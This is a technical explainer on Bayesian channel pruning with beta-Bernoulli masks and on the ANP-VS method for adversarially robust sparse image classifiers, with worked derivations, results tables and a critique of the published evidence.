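Estimating the first term of L(q) requires random masks, and improving q requires knowing how a small change in a_k or b_k would have altered those masks. The solution is to draw the randomness from a fixed source and compute the mask from it with a smooth function. For a beta distribution this is awkward, because converting a uniform random number into a beta-distributed one has no simple formula in general. Lee and colleagues use the Kumaraswamy distribution instead, following *Stick-Breaking Variational Autoencoders* (2016). Its density is

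q(π) = a·b·π^(a−1)·(1 − π^a)^(b−1)

and a draw from it takes one line:

π = (1 − u^(1/b))^(1/a), with u uniform between 0 and 1

With b = 1 and u = 0.3, the formula gives 0.996 for a = 99, 0.7 for a = 1 and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ for a = 0.01. Raising a from 1 to 1.1 with u fixed moves the draw from 0.700 to 0.723. Because the draw changes smoothly with a, gradient descent can be used to adjust a.

The Kumaraswamy distribution closely resembles the beta, and the two are identical when either parameter is 1. The prior Beta(c, 1) is therefore a Kumaraswamy distribution with a = c and b = 1, so q can match the prior exactly when the data provide no evidence for keeping a channel. *Stabilizing the Kumaraswamy Distribution* (2024) lists low-variance gradients as another advantage.

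The mask entry still jumps between 0 and 1, so Lee and colleagues smooth it during training:

m_k = sigmoid( (1/τ) · [ log(π_k/(1 − π_k)) + log(v/(1 − v)) ] )

Here v is a second uniform random number, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The expression in square brackets is positive exactly when v exceeds 1 − π_k, which happens with probability π_k. The temperature τ controls how sharply the sigmoid separates positive from negative values. With π_k = 0.9 and τ = 1, v = 0.3 gives a mask entry of 0.79 and v = 0.05 gives 0.32. At Lee and colleagues' setting of τ = 0.1, the same two draws give more than 0.99999 and 0.0006. As τ approaches zero, the entry becomes one with probability π_k and zero otherwise. *The Concrete Distribution* (2016) states this limit for this type of variable.

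A small temperature doesn't remove all intermediate values. At τ = 0.1, about 11% of the draws for a channel with π_k = 0.5 fall between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with 0.4% for a channel with π_k = 0.99. Training therefore optimises a mask that is only approximately binary, and the approximation is worst for channels with π_k close to 0.5.

Smoothing makes the keep probability trainable, but it does not make the network sparse. *Concrete Dropout* (2017) used the same smoothing to learn dropout rates, and when Lee and colleagues ran it on four combinations of network and dataset, it removed no units. The pressure to remove channels has to come from the prior, through the KL divergence.

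### What it costs to keep a channel

For a channel with parameters a and b, the KL divergence from the prior is

KL = ((a − c)/a) · (−γ − Ψ(b) − 1/b) + log(ab/c) − (b − 1)/b

where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant and Ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The general formula for a Kumaraswamy distribution against a beta prior also contains an infinite sum. *Bayesian Structure Adaptation for Continual Learning* (2019) approximates that sum by its first 11 terms. The sum carries a factor equal to the prior's second parameter minus one, so choosing Beta(c, 1) makes it vanish and leaves an exact expression.

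Setting b = 1 shows where the expression comes from. The density of q is then a·π^(a−1) and that of the prior is c·π^(c−1), so log(q/p) = log(a/c) + (a − c)·log π. Under q, the average of log π is −1/a. Substituting it gives

KL = log(a/c) − 1 + c/a

The mean keep probability is a/(a + 1), so a is the odds of keeping the channel. With c = 0.0001 the costs are:

| a | Mean keep probability | KL cost in nats |
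|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.99 | 12.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 8.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 3.62 |
| 0.001 | just under 0.001 | 1.40 |
| 0.0001 (the prior) | 0.0001 | 0 |

Except close to the prior, each tenfold increase in the odds adds about 2.3 nats to the penalty. Raising a channel's probability from 0.5 to 0.99 adds only 4.6 nats, little more than half the penalty at 0.5. It also prevents the loss from rising on the half of the images for which the channel would otherwise be off. The objective therefore tends to push a useful channel's probability close to 1 and let a useless channel's probability drift back towards 0.

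These penalties trade off against a loss that L(q) sums over the whole training set, which is 50,000 images for CIFAR-10. The penalty for keeping a channel at 0.99 is 12.8 − 1.4 = 11.4 nats higher than for letting it fall just under 0.001, where Lee and colleagues prune. Keeping the channel is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the average loss by more than 11.4/50,000, or about 0.00023 nats per image. That is roughly the effect of raising the probability of the correct class from 0.9000 to 0.9002 on every image. A channel that matters for only one image in a thousand has to lower the loss on those images by 0.23 nats, which means raising the probability of the correct class by about a quarter of its value. In principle, a single image could justify keeping a channel if the channel raised the probability of that image's correct class from 0.00001 to 0.9.

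In practice the designer multiplies the KL term by a weight β, which raises the required gain in proportion, to about 0.0018 nats per image at β = 8. Lee and colleagues tried values from 1 to 8. Madaan and colleagues used the same range for VGG-16 and values up to 12 for LeNet-5-Caffe, their MNIST network.

The prior's parameter c has less influence than β. Making c a hundred times smaller raises the penalty from 12.8 to 17.4 nats at a = 99 and from 1.4 to 5.9 nats at a = 0.001. The difference in penalty between keeping the channel at 0.99 and letting it fall to the pruning threshold therefore hardly changes, going from 11.4 to 11.5 nats. Multiplying β by a hundred would multiply that difference by a hundred.

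Training adjusts both a and b, and the KL divergence from the prior depends on more than the mean keep probability. With a = 1 and b = 999, the mean is 0.001, about the same as with a = 0.001 and b = 1, but the divergence is 7.63 nats instead of 1.40. It is higher because the distribution with b = 999 spreads its probability over values around 0.001, while the prior puts nearly all of its probability on values indistinguishable from zero.

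### From probabilities to a smaller network

Lee and colleagues start from a network already trained in the usual way. Each update draws keep probabilities and masks, runs a batch of images through the masked network, and scales the batch's loss to the size of the training set. It then subtracts the weighted KL penalty and adjusts a_k, b_k and the weights together. The learning rate for the weights is a tenth of the rate for the mask parameters.

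After training, Lee and colleagues compute each channel's mean keep probability,

E[π_k] = b_k · Γ(1 + 1/a_k) · Γ(b_k) / Γ(1 + 1/a_k + b_k)

where Γ is the gamma function, and remove the channel if the result is below 0.001. Thresholds of 0.01 and 0.0001 made no significant difference, which suggests that few channels ended up with probabilities in that range. Madaan and colleagues adopted the same threshold and the same value of c. Their appendix describes the quantity as the expected probability of dropping a unit, but the rule makes sense only for the probability of keeping it. Removing the units least likely to be dropped would destroy the network.

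A fully Bayesian prediction would average the network's output over many random masks. Lee and colleagues instead multiply each surviving channel by its mean keep probability and run the network once. This saves computation, but the results can differ because the network is nonlinear. Suppose a unit computes max(0, m − 0.5), where m is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Its average output over the two masks is 0.25, but using the mean mask value of 0.5 gives 0. The discrepancy shrinks as keep probabilities approach 0 or 1, and Lee and colleagues report that the shortcut works well in practice. The shortcut also makes the finished network deterministic, so the same image always gets the same output.

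On MNIST, a fully connected network with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 500 and 300 neurons kept 137 inputs and 90 and 37 neurons in the two hidden layers. The mask removed 83% of the units, and test error fell from 1.63% to 1.59%. On CIFAR-10, a VGG network pruned with the weakest penalty needed 3.0 times fewer arithmetic operations, and its error fell from 7.13% to 6.45%. With the strongest penalty it needed 5.3 times fewer, but its error rose to 7.40%. These figures are medians of three runs. They show that the mask can find channels that a network does not need on clean images, but pruning on that basis gave almost no protection under attack in Madaan and colleagues' tests.

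The KL penalty is the same for every channel, however much computation the channel uses. In LeNet-5-Caffe, a small convolutional network, the first two layers have only 20 and 50 filters, while the fully connected layers have hundreds of units. Lee and colleagues multiplied β by 20 and 8 for the first two layers, which would otherwise contribute too little to the total penalty. The β chosen for each layer therefore partly determines where pruning happens.

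### Letting the mask depend on the image

With one keep probability per channel, a channel that helps only with pictures of ships has to be either available for every image or absent from all of them. Lee and colleagues' second model lets the probability vary with the channel's input x_k:

φ_k(x_k) = π_k · clamp( s_k · (x_k − μ_k)/σ_k + t_k )

In a convolutional layer, x_k is the average of the channel's feature map. It is standardized using its mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k, then adjusted by a scale s_k and a shift t_k, which training fits. The clamp function limits the result to a range just inside 0 and 1. With π_k = 0.9, s_k = 0.5 and t_k = 0.1, an input one standard deviation above its mean gives the channel a 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 probability of staying on. For an input one standard deviation below the mean, the expression inside the clamp is −0.4, which the clamp raises to just above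 0, so the channel is almost certainly off.

A high shift t_k keeps a channel on even when its input is weak. To discourage this, Lee and colleagues give t_k a normal prior centred on zero and learn an approximate posterior for it too. They first prune the network with the ordinary mask, then train the input-dependent part with the distribution of π_k fixed. Since φ_k never exceeds π_k, the second stage can only make the network sparser.

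At the same error of 1.59% on MNIST, the second stage reduced the surviving units from 137, 90 and 37 to an average of 93, 35 and 25 per image. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-10. One setting of the input-dependent model needed 4.60 times fewer operations than the original network at 7.04% error, while the ordinary mask needed 4.35 times fewer at 7.18% but used slightly less memory. Images of different classes used mostly the same channels in the early layers, while each class tended to use its own in the later layers.

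Madaan and colleagues use the version with fixed keep probabilities rather than the input-dependent one, so an attacker who alters an image cannot also alter the mask that determines which channels take part in classifying it.

### Earlier Bayesian routes to sparsity

Both earlier approaches grew out of dropout, a training technique that multiplies units by random zeros and ones to stop them from relying too heavily on one another. Dropout usually uses a fixed rate and leaves the finished network at full size. A common variant multiplies the units by Gaussian noise with mean 1 and variance α = p/(1 − p), where p is the equivalent dropout rate.

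In 2015 Kingma, Salimans and Welling showed that training with this noise amounts to variational inference with a prior under which every order of magnitude of a weight is equally likely. Their "variational dropout" could therefore learn the rate from the data, but they limited it to p ≤ 0.5 because larger values made the gradients too noisy. In *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks*, Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov (2017) removed that limit and gave every weight its own rate. They wrote each noisy weight as θ + σε, where θ is its mean and ε is standard normal noise, and learned σ directly, so the noise no longer multiplies the gradient for θ. A weight whose rate approaches 1 is almost entirely noise, so they set it to zero once log α exceeds 3, which corresponds to p of about 0.95.

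The method used by Molchanov and colleagues cut the number of weights in a VGG network by a factor of 48 without changing its 7.3% error on CIFAR-10. Starting from random weights worked less well because the method removed many of them before training had made them useful. Molchanov and colleagues therefore started with a trained network, as Lee and colleagues later did. However, the pruning was unstructured, and the scattered zeros it left give little speedup in standard software.

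*Structured Bayesian Pruning via Log-Normal Multiplicative Noise* (Neklyudov, Molchanov and colleagues, 2017) moved the noise from single weights to whole neurons and channels. The method multiplies each channel's output by a positive random number whose logarithm follows a normal distribution, and learns the mean and spread of that logarithm. The earlier prior fails here because its total probability is infinite, and with log-normal noise the best solution is to make the spread infinite and ignore the data. Neklyudov and colleagues therefore truncate both the prior and the noise distribution so that the noise lies between e⁻²⁰ and 1. This makes the prior proper, whereas Lee and colleagues' beta prior is proper without truncation.

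Neklyudov and colleagues remove a channel when the mean of its noise is smaller than its standard deviation. A zero-or-one mask with keep probability π has a mean of π and a standard deviation of √(π(1 − π)), so the same rule would remove every channel with a keep probability below one half. Molchanov and colleagues' threshold corresponds to a keep probability of about 0.05, and Lee and colleagues' to 0.001. The comparison is rough because the noise distributions differ, but it shows that pruning thresholds are conventions specific to each method. *BMRS* (2024) continues the log-normal approach with pruning rules that need no tuned threshold. *Bayesian Sparsification Methods for Deep Complex-valued Networks* (2020) describes a 2018 variant of variational dropout that gives each weight a proper normal prior and learns the prior's width.

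When researchers gave the training images random labels, networks trained with ordinary dropout still memorised them. Training with the sparsifying priors of the two 2017 methods instead removed every weight or neuron, leaving a network that gave the same answer to every image. Memorising the labels would have increased the penalty for information in the weights by more than it reduced the loss. Molchanov and colleagues could make a network keep the random labels by training it on them beforehand, but that network scored lower on the variational objective than the empty one.

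### Which parts are Bayesian

The beta-Bernoulli model gives only the keep probabilities a full Bayesian treatment, with a prior and a learned approximation to the posterior. Training finds a single value for each weight, so the model does not represent uncertainty about the weights. Neklyudov and colleagues divide their model in the same way, whereas the adversarially trained Bayesian network in Madaan and colleagues' comparison treats the weights themselves as random.

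The designer chooses c, the temperature and the pruning threshold by hand. The weight β doesn't come from Bayes' rule either. At β = 1, maximising L(q) finds the member of the family closest to the posterior. Lee and colleagues note that a larger β still gives a valid lower bound on log p(D). However, a larger β is meant to pull q closer to the prior than the data warrant.

Even the uncertainty the model does learn has little effect on the final predictions. Replacing each random mask entry with its mean discards the spread of the distribution and leaves a fixed multiplier for each channel. When Neklyudov and colleagues averaged predictions over many random draws of their noise, accuracy hardly improved. They concluded that the learned distributions had low variance.

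The approximation also treats channels as independent. Suppose two channels compute the same feature and only one is needed. The exact posterior could represent keeping one or the other, but q gives each channel its own probability. If both have a keep probability of 0.5, a quarter of the images will have neither. Keeping both at 0.99 avoids this but adds 25.6 nats to the KL term. Keeping one and letting the other return to the prior adds only 12.8, so the objective is better when the duplicate is removed, though the KL term doesn't determine which of the two is kept.

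## Training the mask against an attacker

A beta-Bernoulli mask learned from clean images gives almost no protection, because its objective doesn't measure how the network behaves under attack. To build ANP-VS, Madaan and colleagues kept Lee and colleagues' mask, prior and pruning threshold, but computed the mask's loss on adversarial examples. They also added a penalty on vulnerability, the average change that an attack causes in the latent features. The penalty contributed little to the resulting gain in robustness, most of which came with the mask.

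### One training step

Training starts from a dense network already trained on clean images. Each step draws a random mask M and runs PGD on the masked network, θ ⊙ M, to turn each clean image x into an adversarial version x̃. The attack therefore changes with the mask during training.

The next update adjusts the parameters a_k and b_k, which determine each channel's keep probability:

minimise over a, b: −Σₙ E_q[ log p(yₙ | x̃ₙ, mₙ, θ) ] + β · KL(q ‖ prior)

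The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the adversarial examples, averaged over random masks. The second term is the same penalty for keeping channels that is used with clean images.

The weights have a different objective:

minimise over θ: average of L(θ ⊙ M, x̃, y) + λ · V

V is the network's vulnerability, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on it. V compares the features of each clean image with those of its adversarial version, so this update also needs a pass over the clean images. The KL term appears only in the mask's objective, and V appears only in the weights' objective.

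The example commands that Madaan and colleagues published with their code run this procedure for 200 passes through the training set, with these settings:

| Dataset | Network | ε | Step size | PGD steps in training | β | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 0.3 | 0.01 | 20 | 4 | 0.001 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 0.03 | 0.007 | 10 | 2 | 0.0001 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 0.03 | 0.007 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

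On MNIST, the training attack takes 20 steps of 0.01, so it can change a pixel by at most 0.2 from its starting value. It can reach the edge of the 0.3 budget only if it starts away from the clean image.

The mask's objective above has the opposite sign from Equation 9 in Madaan and colleagues' paper. They take the lower bound that Lee and colleagues maximise, weight its KL term by β, and write that it should be minimised. Minimising it would make the correct class as improbable as possible and push the mask as far from the prior as possible. Their network classified most attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, which a network trained that way could not do, so the error is almost certainly in the printed formula and not in the experiments.

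The appendix's reference to the probability of *dropping* a unit, where the pruning threshold concerns keeping it, is a similar slip.

### Why the mask drops channels that carry the attack

Vulnerability is absent from the mask's objective, yet the mask still tends to remove channels through which the attack works. The gradient shows why. Suppose channel k has output z_k for the clean image and z̃_k for the adversarial one, and the mask multiplies it by m_k. Let g_k be the rate at which the loss rises with the masked output. Then

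∂L/∂m_k = g_k · z̃_k = g_k · z_k + g_k · (z̃_k − z_k)

For a channel that produces a whole feature map, the gradient is the sum of this expression over all positions. The term g_k · z_k reflects what the channel contributes on the clean image. It is negative for a channel that supports the correct class, so gradient descent raises m_k. The other term reflects what the attack has changed. PGD searches for changes that raise the loss, so this term tends to be positive in the channels that carry the attack, which lowers m_k. The keep probability falls when this positive term is larger than the negative contribution from the clean image.

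Suppose a network chooses between two classes. Its margin is the correct class's score minus the other's, and its loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)). Channel A adds 2.0 to the margin on a clean image and 1.5 under attack. Channel B adds 1.0 on the clean image but subtracts 0.5 under attack.

On the clean image, removing B lowers the margin from 3.0 to 2.0 and raises the loss from 0.049 to 0.127, so a mask trained on clean images would keep B. Under attack, removing B raises the margin from 1.0 to 1.5 and lowers the loss from 0.313 to 0.201, so a mask trained on adversarial examples would drop it.

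The attacker can then concentrate on A. If the new attack reduces A's contribution from 1.5 to 1.2, the loss is 0.263, which is still lower than before B was removed. If it reduces the contribution to 0.9, the loss is 0.341, which is higher than before. A mask trained on a fixed set of adversarial examples would not account for this response, so ANP-VS generates new examples at every step.

Whether the mask keeps a channel depends on how much the channel helps under attack, not just on how much the attack distorts it. A third channel might add 3.0 to the margin on the clean image and 2.0 under attack. The attack changes its contribution twice as much as A's, but it is still the most useful of the three, so the mask would keep it. A heavily distorted channel that later layers don't use has almost no effect on the loss, so the KL penalty removes it as it would any unused channel.

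*Distortion diminishing with vulnerability filters pruning* prunes filters more directly, using a vulnerability score computed from the distortion of each filter's latent features. A channel that the network needs can also have a high score. The mask in ANP-VS avoids this problem because it is trained on the loss.

The KL term also removes channels that help only slightly. At the CIFAR-10 setting of β = 2, a channel is worth keeping only if it lowers the average loss on attacked images by more than about 0.00046 nats, so many of the channels that ANP-VS removes are probably redundant rather than harmful. ANP-VS removed only slightly more units than Bayesian pruning on clean images did: 76.5% versus 75.9% on CIFAR-10, 84.2% versus 83.5% on MNIST, and 66.8% versus 63.5% on CIFAR-100. If the attack affected pruning, it mainly changed which units were removed, rather than how many.

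### What the vulnerability penalty does

The penalty λV pushes the weights to produce similar features for a clean image and its adversarial version. TRADES, the variant of adversarial training in Madaan and colleagues' comparison, works on a similar principle at the network's output. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Neural architecture search for adversarial robustness via learnable pruning*, write its objective as

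L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over permitted x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term trains the network f on the clean image, and the second penalises the largest change in its prediction that an attacker can cause. This λ is unrelated to the one in ANP-VS, and a smaller value strengthens the penalty. TRADES lets hidden features change as long as the prediction stays the same, whereas vulnerability suppression penalises those changes even when later layers would cancel or discard them.

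A network can reduce such a penalty without becoming more robust, because rescaling a channel changes the channel's measured distortion but not the network's predictions. Training therefore favors weights that shrink the features, and a fall in V alone doesn't show that the penalty has weakened the attack.

It is hard to judge from the published settings how strongly the penalty acts. For the same VGG-16 architecture, λ is a thousand times larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training without the penalty gave a vulnerability of 0.050 on CIFAR-10, so λV would be 0.000005, which is negligible beside a typical cross-entropy loss of around 1 on attacked images. On CIFAR-100, with a vulnerability of 0.079, λV would be 0.008. Either the penalty had very little influence on the CIFAR-10 network, or the code sums the distortions where the formula averages them, which would make the penalty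 much larger.

### Accuracy on three datasets

Madaan and colleagues tested each network with 40 steps of PGD at the budget used in training and averaged the results over five runs. Their "pretrained" adversarial training starts from a normally trained network, as ANP-VS does, while plain adversarial training starts from random weights. ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers, alternates between training the weights and projecting them onto the permitted number of non-zero values. Here it removed individual weights during adversarial training, 80% of them on MNIST and 75% on the other two datasets. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in per cent.

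| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.14 / 88.03 | 87.50 / 49.85 | 57.79 / 19.07 |
| Pretrained adversarial training | 99.18 / 88.26 | 87.50 / 52.25 | 57.14 / 19.86 |
| TRADES | 99.07 / 89.67 | 80.33 / 52.08 | 56.70 / 21.21 |
| ADMM pruning | 99.01 / 88.47 | 78.15 / 47.37 | 52.52 / 19.65 |
| ANP-VS | 99.05 / 91.31 | 88.18 / 56.21 | 59.15 / 22.35 |

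ANP-VS has the highest robust accuracy on all three datasets. It beats plain adversarial training by 6.36 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 3.28 on both CIFAR-100 and MNIST. Pretrained adversarial training is a fairer comparison because it has the same starting point as ANP-VS. ANP-VS beats it by 3.96 points on CIFAR-10, 2.49 on CIFAR-100 and 3.05 on MNIST. These results support the claim that pruning can add robustness, at least under this attack.

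On the two CIFAR datasets, ANP-VS also has the highest clean accuracy of the adversarially trained networks. On MNIST, it is slightly below plain adversarial training. As is usual with adversarial training, its clean accuracy is still lower than that of normally trained networks, which reached 92.76% on CIFAR-10 and 67.44% on CIFAR-100.

Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives approximately the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack. On CIFAR-10 this share is 59.7% for pretrained adversarial training, 63.7% for ANP-VS and 64.8% for TRADES. ANP-VS therefore beats TRADES in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 only because its clean accuracy is higher. On CIFAR-100 the two are practically tied, with shares of 37.8% for ANP-VS and 37.4% for TRADES. ANP-VS has a clearly higher share than TRADES only on MNIST, at 92.2% against 90.5%.

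Madaan and colleagues also ran a transfer attack, in which the attacker creates altered images using a separate adversarially trained network and applies them to the defended one. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 71.44% for ANP-VS, 66.10% for pretrained adversarial training and 63.70% for plain adversarial training. ANP-VS leads plain adversarial training by more than it did under the direct attack, but the comparison gives ANP-VS an advantage because the attacker's network had the same kind of training as the plain baseline, and adversarial examples usually transfer better between similar networks.

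### Separating the mask from the penalty

Madaan and colleagues tested the two parts of ANP-VS, the mask and the vulnerability penalty, separately and together on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training alone gave a robust accuracy of 49.85%. Adding the penalty raised this to 51.52%, adding the mask instead raised it to 55.63%, and adding both raised it to 56.21%. The penalty added 1.67 points without the mask but only 0.58 with it. Their effects therefore partly overlap, because the mask already reduces the measured vulnerability by switching units off.

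The baseline in this comparison started from random weights, so the mask's apparent gain of 5.78 points includes the benefit of pretraining. If the mask-only network started from a pretrained one, as the full method does, the total gain of 6.36 points breaks down as follows:

| Change | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training from random weights | 49.85% | |
| Starting from a pretrained network | 52.25% | 2.40 |
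| Adding the mask | 55.63% | 3.38 |
| Adding the vulnerability penalty | 56.21% | 0.58 |

The mask accounts for the largest share of the gain in robust accuracy, but more than a third comes from starting with a pretrained network. Pretraining raised robust accuracy by more than the penalty did on its own, and it requires no new method.

Madaan and colleagues attribute the gain to lower vulnerability, which is the average distortion of a network's units. ANP-VS has the lowest vulnerability on every dataset, and on CIFAR-10 it scores 0.019, compared with 0.050 for adversarial training. But the average counts removed units as zeros. Switching off a random 76.5% of the adversarially trained network's units, without changing the rest, would have cut its vulnerability to about 0.012. The remaining units in ANP-VS had an average distortion of about 0.081, higher than the adversarially trained network's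 0.050. The same calculation gives 0.107 for ANP-VS and 0.045 for adversarial training on MNIST, and 0.105 and 0.079 on CIFAR-100.

These estimates assume that every layer lost the same share of its units, and the surviving units may have larger outputs because there are fewer of them. Madaan and colleagues' histograms of distortion in the first layer look more favourable, with many units at zero and low distortion among the rest. Over the whole network, though, the zeros are enough to account for the fall in vulnerability. The figures provide no evidence that ANP-VS keeps the channels that an attack distorts least.

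### Learning the mask first and freezing it

The number of channels removed can't explain ANP-VS's gain in robust accuracy. When Madaan and colleagues learned a mask on clean images and froze it before adversarial training, it removed about as many units as ANP-VS does but raised robust accuracy only marginally.

The frozen mask differs from the ANP-VS mask in three ways: it was learned from clean images, it stayed fixed as the weights changed, and it did not switch channels on and off at random during adversarial training. The experiment shows that at least one of these differences matters, but not which, so it does not establish that ANP-VS succeeds because it chooses better channels.

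Two further tests would help separate them. The first is to freeze the final ANP-VS mask and adversarially train a new network with that structure. If the new network matched ANP-VS, the choice of channels would explain the gain. The second is to adversarially train a dense network with random masks but no KL penalty, so that it keeps all its channels. If that network matched ANP-VS, pruning would be unnecessary.

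### A mask from an information bottleneck

Madaan and colleagues also replaced the beta-Bernoulli mask with one based on the variational information bottleneck, a pruning method that Dai, Zhu and Wipf published in 2018. This method multiplies each channel's output by a random number drawn from a normal distribution whose mean μ and standard deviation σ are learned. The larger σ is relative to μ, the noisier the channel's output and the less information it carries to the next layer.

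The objective adds a penalty for each channel proportional to log(1 + μ²/σ²), which limits how much information the channel can pass on. The penalty is 4.6 units for a channel with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, but 0.01 for one with μ = 0.1 and σ = 1. Training reduces the ratio μ²/σ² for channels that do not lower the loss enough to offset their penalty, and the method removes those whose ratio approaches zero. The trade-off between usefulness and penalty is much the same as in the beta-Bernoulli model, although this method has no keep probability.

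The two masks perform similarly on clean images. In Lee and colleagues' tests of a VGG network on CIFAR-10, the information bottleneck mask had 7.01% error with 3.3 times fewer operations than the original network, and the beta-Bernoulli mask had 6.45% error with 3.0 times fewer.

Madaan and colleagues trained the information-bottleneck mask on adversarial examples and measured 53.41% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The same type of mask reached 12.28% when trained on clean images, so nearly all of its robustness came from adversarial training. The adversarially trained mask scored 3.56 points above plain adversarial training but only 1.16 above the pretrained version. The beta-Bernoulli mask without the vulnerability penalty did better, at 55.63%. More than one kind of mask thus seems able to give a modest gain, but the size of the gain in ANP-VS depends on the particular mask or on how well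 its settings suit the task.

### Regularisation as a rival explanation

Training a network with random masks, which switch off some of its channels, often improves its performance on new images, even if the masking permanently removes nothing. This effect is called regularisation, and it was the original purpose of dropout.

Lee and colleagues' results on clean images suggest its rough size. On CIFAR-100, the beta-Bernoulli mask reduced a VGG network's error from 33.10% to 28.97%. Concrete dropout, which removed no units, reduced it to 30.31%, about two thirds of the mask's improvement. On CIFAR-10, the mask reduced the error from 7.13% to 6.45%, and concrete dropout reduced it to 6.94%, less than a third of the mask's improvement. Both methods also trained the network further after its initial training, which may have contributed.

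In Madaan and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, Bayesian pruning without adversarial training raised the normally trained network's clean accuracy by 1.96 points. ANP-VS raised clean accuracy by 2.01 points over pretrained adversarial training. The gain is almost the same with and without an attacker, so it probably has little to do with removing features that help the attacker.

Better generalisation could also raise robust accuracy, because a network has to recognise an image before it can recognise an altered version of it. Apart from any gain in clean accuracy, regularisation can also help a network resist attacks on images it has not seen in training. In the main comparison, the closest test of randomness without pruning is the adversarially trained Bayesian network, whose weights are random. Its robust accuracy was 2.02 points above plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, 0.41 on MNIST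 and 0.33 on CIFAR-100. These gains are smaller than those of ANP-VS, but random weights differ from random channel masks, so the comparison does not establish how much regularisation contributes.

Tuning could also explain the gains. ANP-VS adds two settings, β and λ, whose values vary by factors of 4 and 1,000 between datasets. A method with more settings has more chances to score well on a particular test, which matters more when the lead is small, such as the 1.14 points over TRADES on CIFAR-100. The 3.38 points that the mask added on CIFAR-10 are harder to explain by tuning.

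### Later comparisons

An independent rerun of ANP-VS could show whether the gain holds under other training conditions. Li and colleagues do not provide one, although they describe ANP-VS as the most relevant earlier work and state that it performs poorly at high pruning ratios. Their method, ANAS-P, also learns a mask over channels during adversarial training, but without a prior.

Their experiments do not test that statement. They compare ANAS-P with two other pruning methods, ADMM and HYDRA, which scores each weight by its importance for the adversarial loss. They cite ANP-VS but report no accuracy for it at any sparsity, so their results neither confirm the gain that Madaan and colleagues found nor show that ANAS-P improves on ANP-VS.

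Comparing robust accuracy across the two papers would be misleading. Both groups trained a dense VGG-16 with TRADES on CIFAR-10, but its robust accuracy was 52.08% in Madaan and colleagues' test and 43.91% in Li and colleagues'. Li and colleagues used a slightly larger perturbation budget of 8/255 and 50 PGD steps with 10 restarts, and their training may also have differed. The 8.17-point difference between the tests is about twice the 4.13-point lead that ANP-VS, at 56.21%, had over TRADES.

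Li and colleagues' results raise a doubt about ADMM pruning, one of the original baselines. In their tests with TRADES, ADMM at 90% sparsity in the convolutional layers reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.2 points from the dense network's 78.26%. In Madaan and colleagues' tests, ADMM at only 75% sparsity was 9.35 points below dense adversarial training. The two groups used different forms of adversarial training, so the losses are not strictly comparable, but ADMM can probably do better than it did in the original comparison. ANP-VS's 8.84-point lead over ADMM in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore weaker evidence for the learned mask than its smaller lead over pretrained adversarial training.

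## Sampling connections and competing units during training

ANP-VS starts from a trained dense network and removes whole channels at the end. *Training Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Bayesian Connectivity Sampling* (Özdenizci and Legenstein, 2021) applies Bayesian reasoning to single weights and keeps the network sparse throughout training. *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (Panousis, Chatzis and colleagues, 2021) groups units into small blocks in which one randomly chosen unit passes on its output, and uses a prior to infer which connections or blocks the network needs. Both papers report high accuracy under attack, but Özdenizci and Legenstein's results are much easier to check because only their network is fixed once training ends.

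### How connectivity sampling works

The idea of sampling connections comes from models of the brain, where connections between neurons keep changing randomly. *Synaptic Sampling* (Kappel, Habenschuss and colleagues, 2015) proposed that these changes amount to drawing connections from a posterior distribution. *Deep Rewiring* (Bellec, Kappel and colleagues, 2017) turned the idea into a training algorithm for sparse artificial networks, and Özdenizci and Legenstein combined it with adversarial training.

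Each possible connection k has a fixed sign s_k, either +1 or −1, and a trainable parameter θ_k. Its weight is

w_k = s_k · θ_k if θ_k > 0, and 0 otherwise

so the connection exists only while its parameter is positive. The log-posterior over all the parameters adds a prior that favours sparse connectivity to the loss on adversarial examples:

log p(θ | D) = log p(θ) − Σₙ L(w, x̃ₙ, yₙ) + constant

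Here x̃ₙ is the adversarial version of training image n. Ordinary training would climb towards a single peak of this function. Özdenizci and Legenstein use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which Welling and Teh published in 2011 and which adds random noise to every step:

θ_k ← θ_k + η · ∂ log p(θ | D)/∂θ_k + √(2η) · ν

The step size is η, and ν is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. The noise keeps the parameters moving, and with small steps and a long enough run, the time they spend in any region becomes proportional to its posterior probability. The network at a late step is therefore approximately a random draw from the posterior. In practice, the sum over a batch of images, scaled up to the size of the training set, replaces the full sum.

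After each update, the method removes every connection whose parameter has turned negative and activates an equal number of others, chosen at random (Lei, Xu and colleagues, 2023, *Balance is Essence*). A network with a million possible connections and 99% weight sparsity therefore has 10,000 active connections after every update, although the number in each layer can change.

The table follows one connection with a sign of −1 and a starting parameter of 0.020. The numbers are invented. The step size is 0.000002, which gives the noise a standard deviation of 0.002, and the prior is exponential, with a constant gradient of −500. At the first update, the loss gradient averages 0.08 per image, or 4,000 in total over 50,000 images, which lowers the parameter by 0.008.

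| Update | Change from loss | Change from prior | Noise | New parameter | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.008 | −0.001 | +0.002 | 0.013 | −0.013 |
| 2 | −0.008 | −0.001 | −0.001 | 0.003 | −0.003 |
| 3 | −0.005 | −0.001 | +0.001 | −0.002 | 0 |

The connection disappears at the third update. Without the fixed sign, its weight would have crossed zero and become positive. The replacement has its own sign, and if its weight starts near zero and the loss gradient pushes against that sign, it will probably disappear within a few updates too. Training thus picks new connections at random, and the adversarial loss largely determines which of them last.

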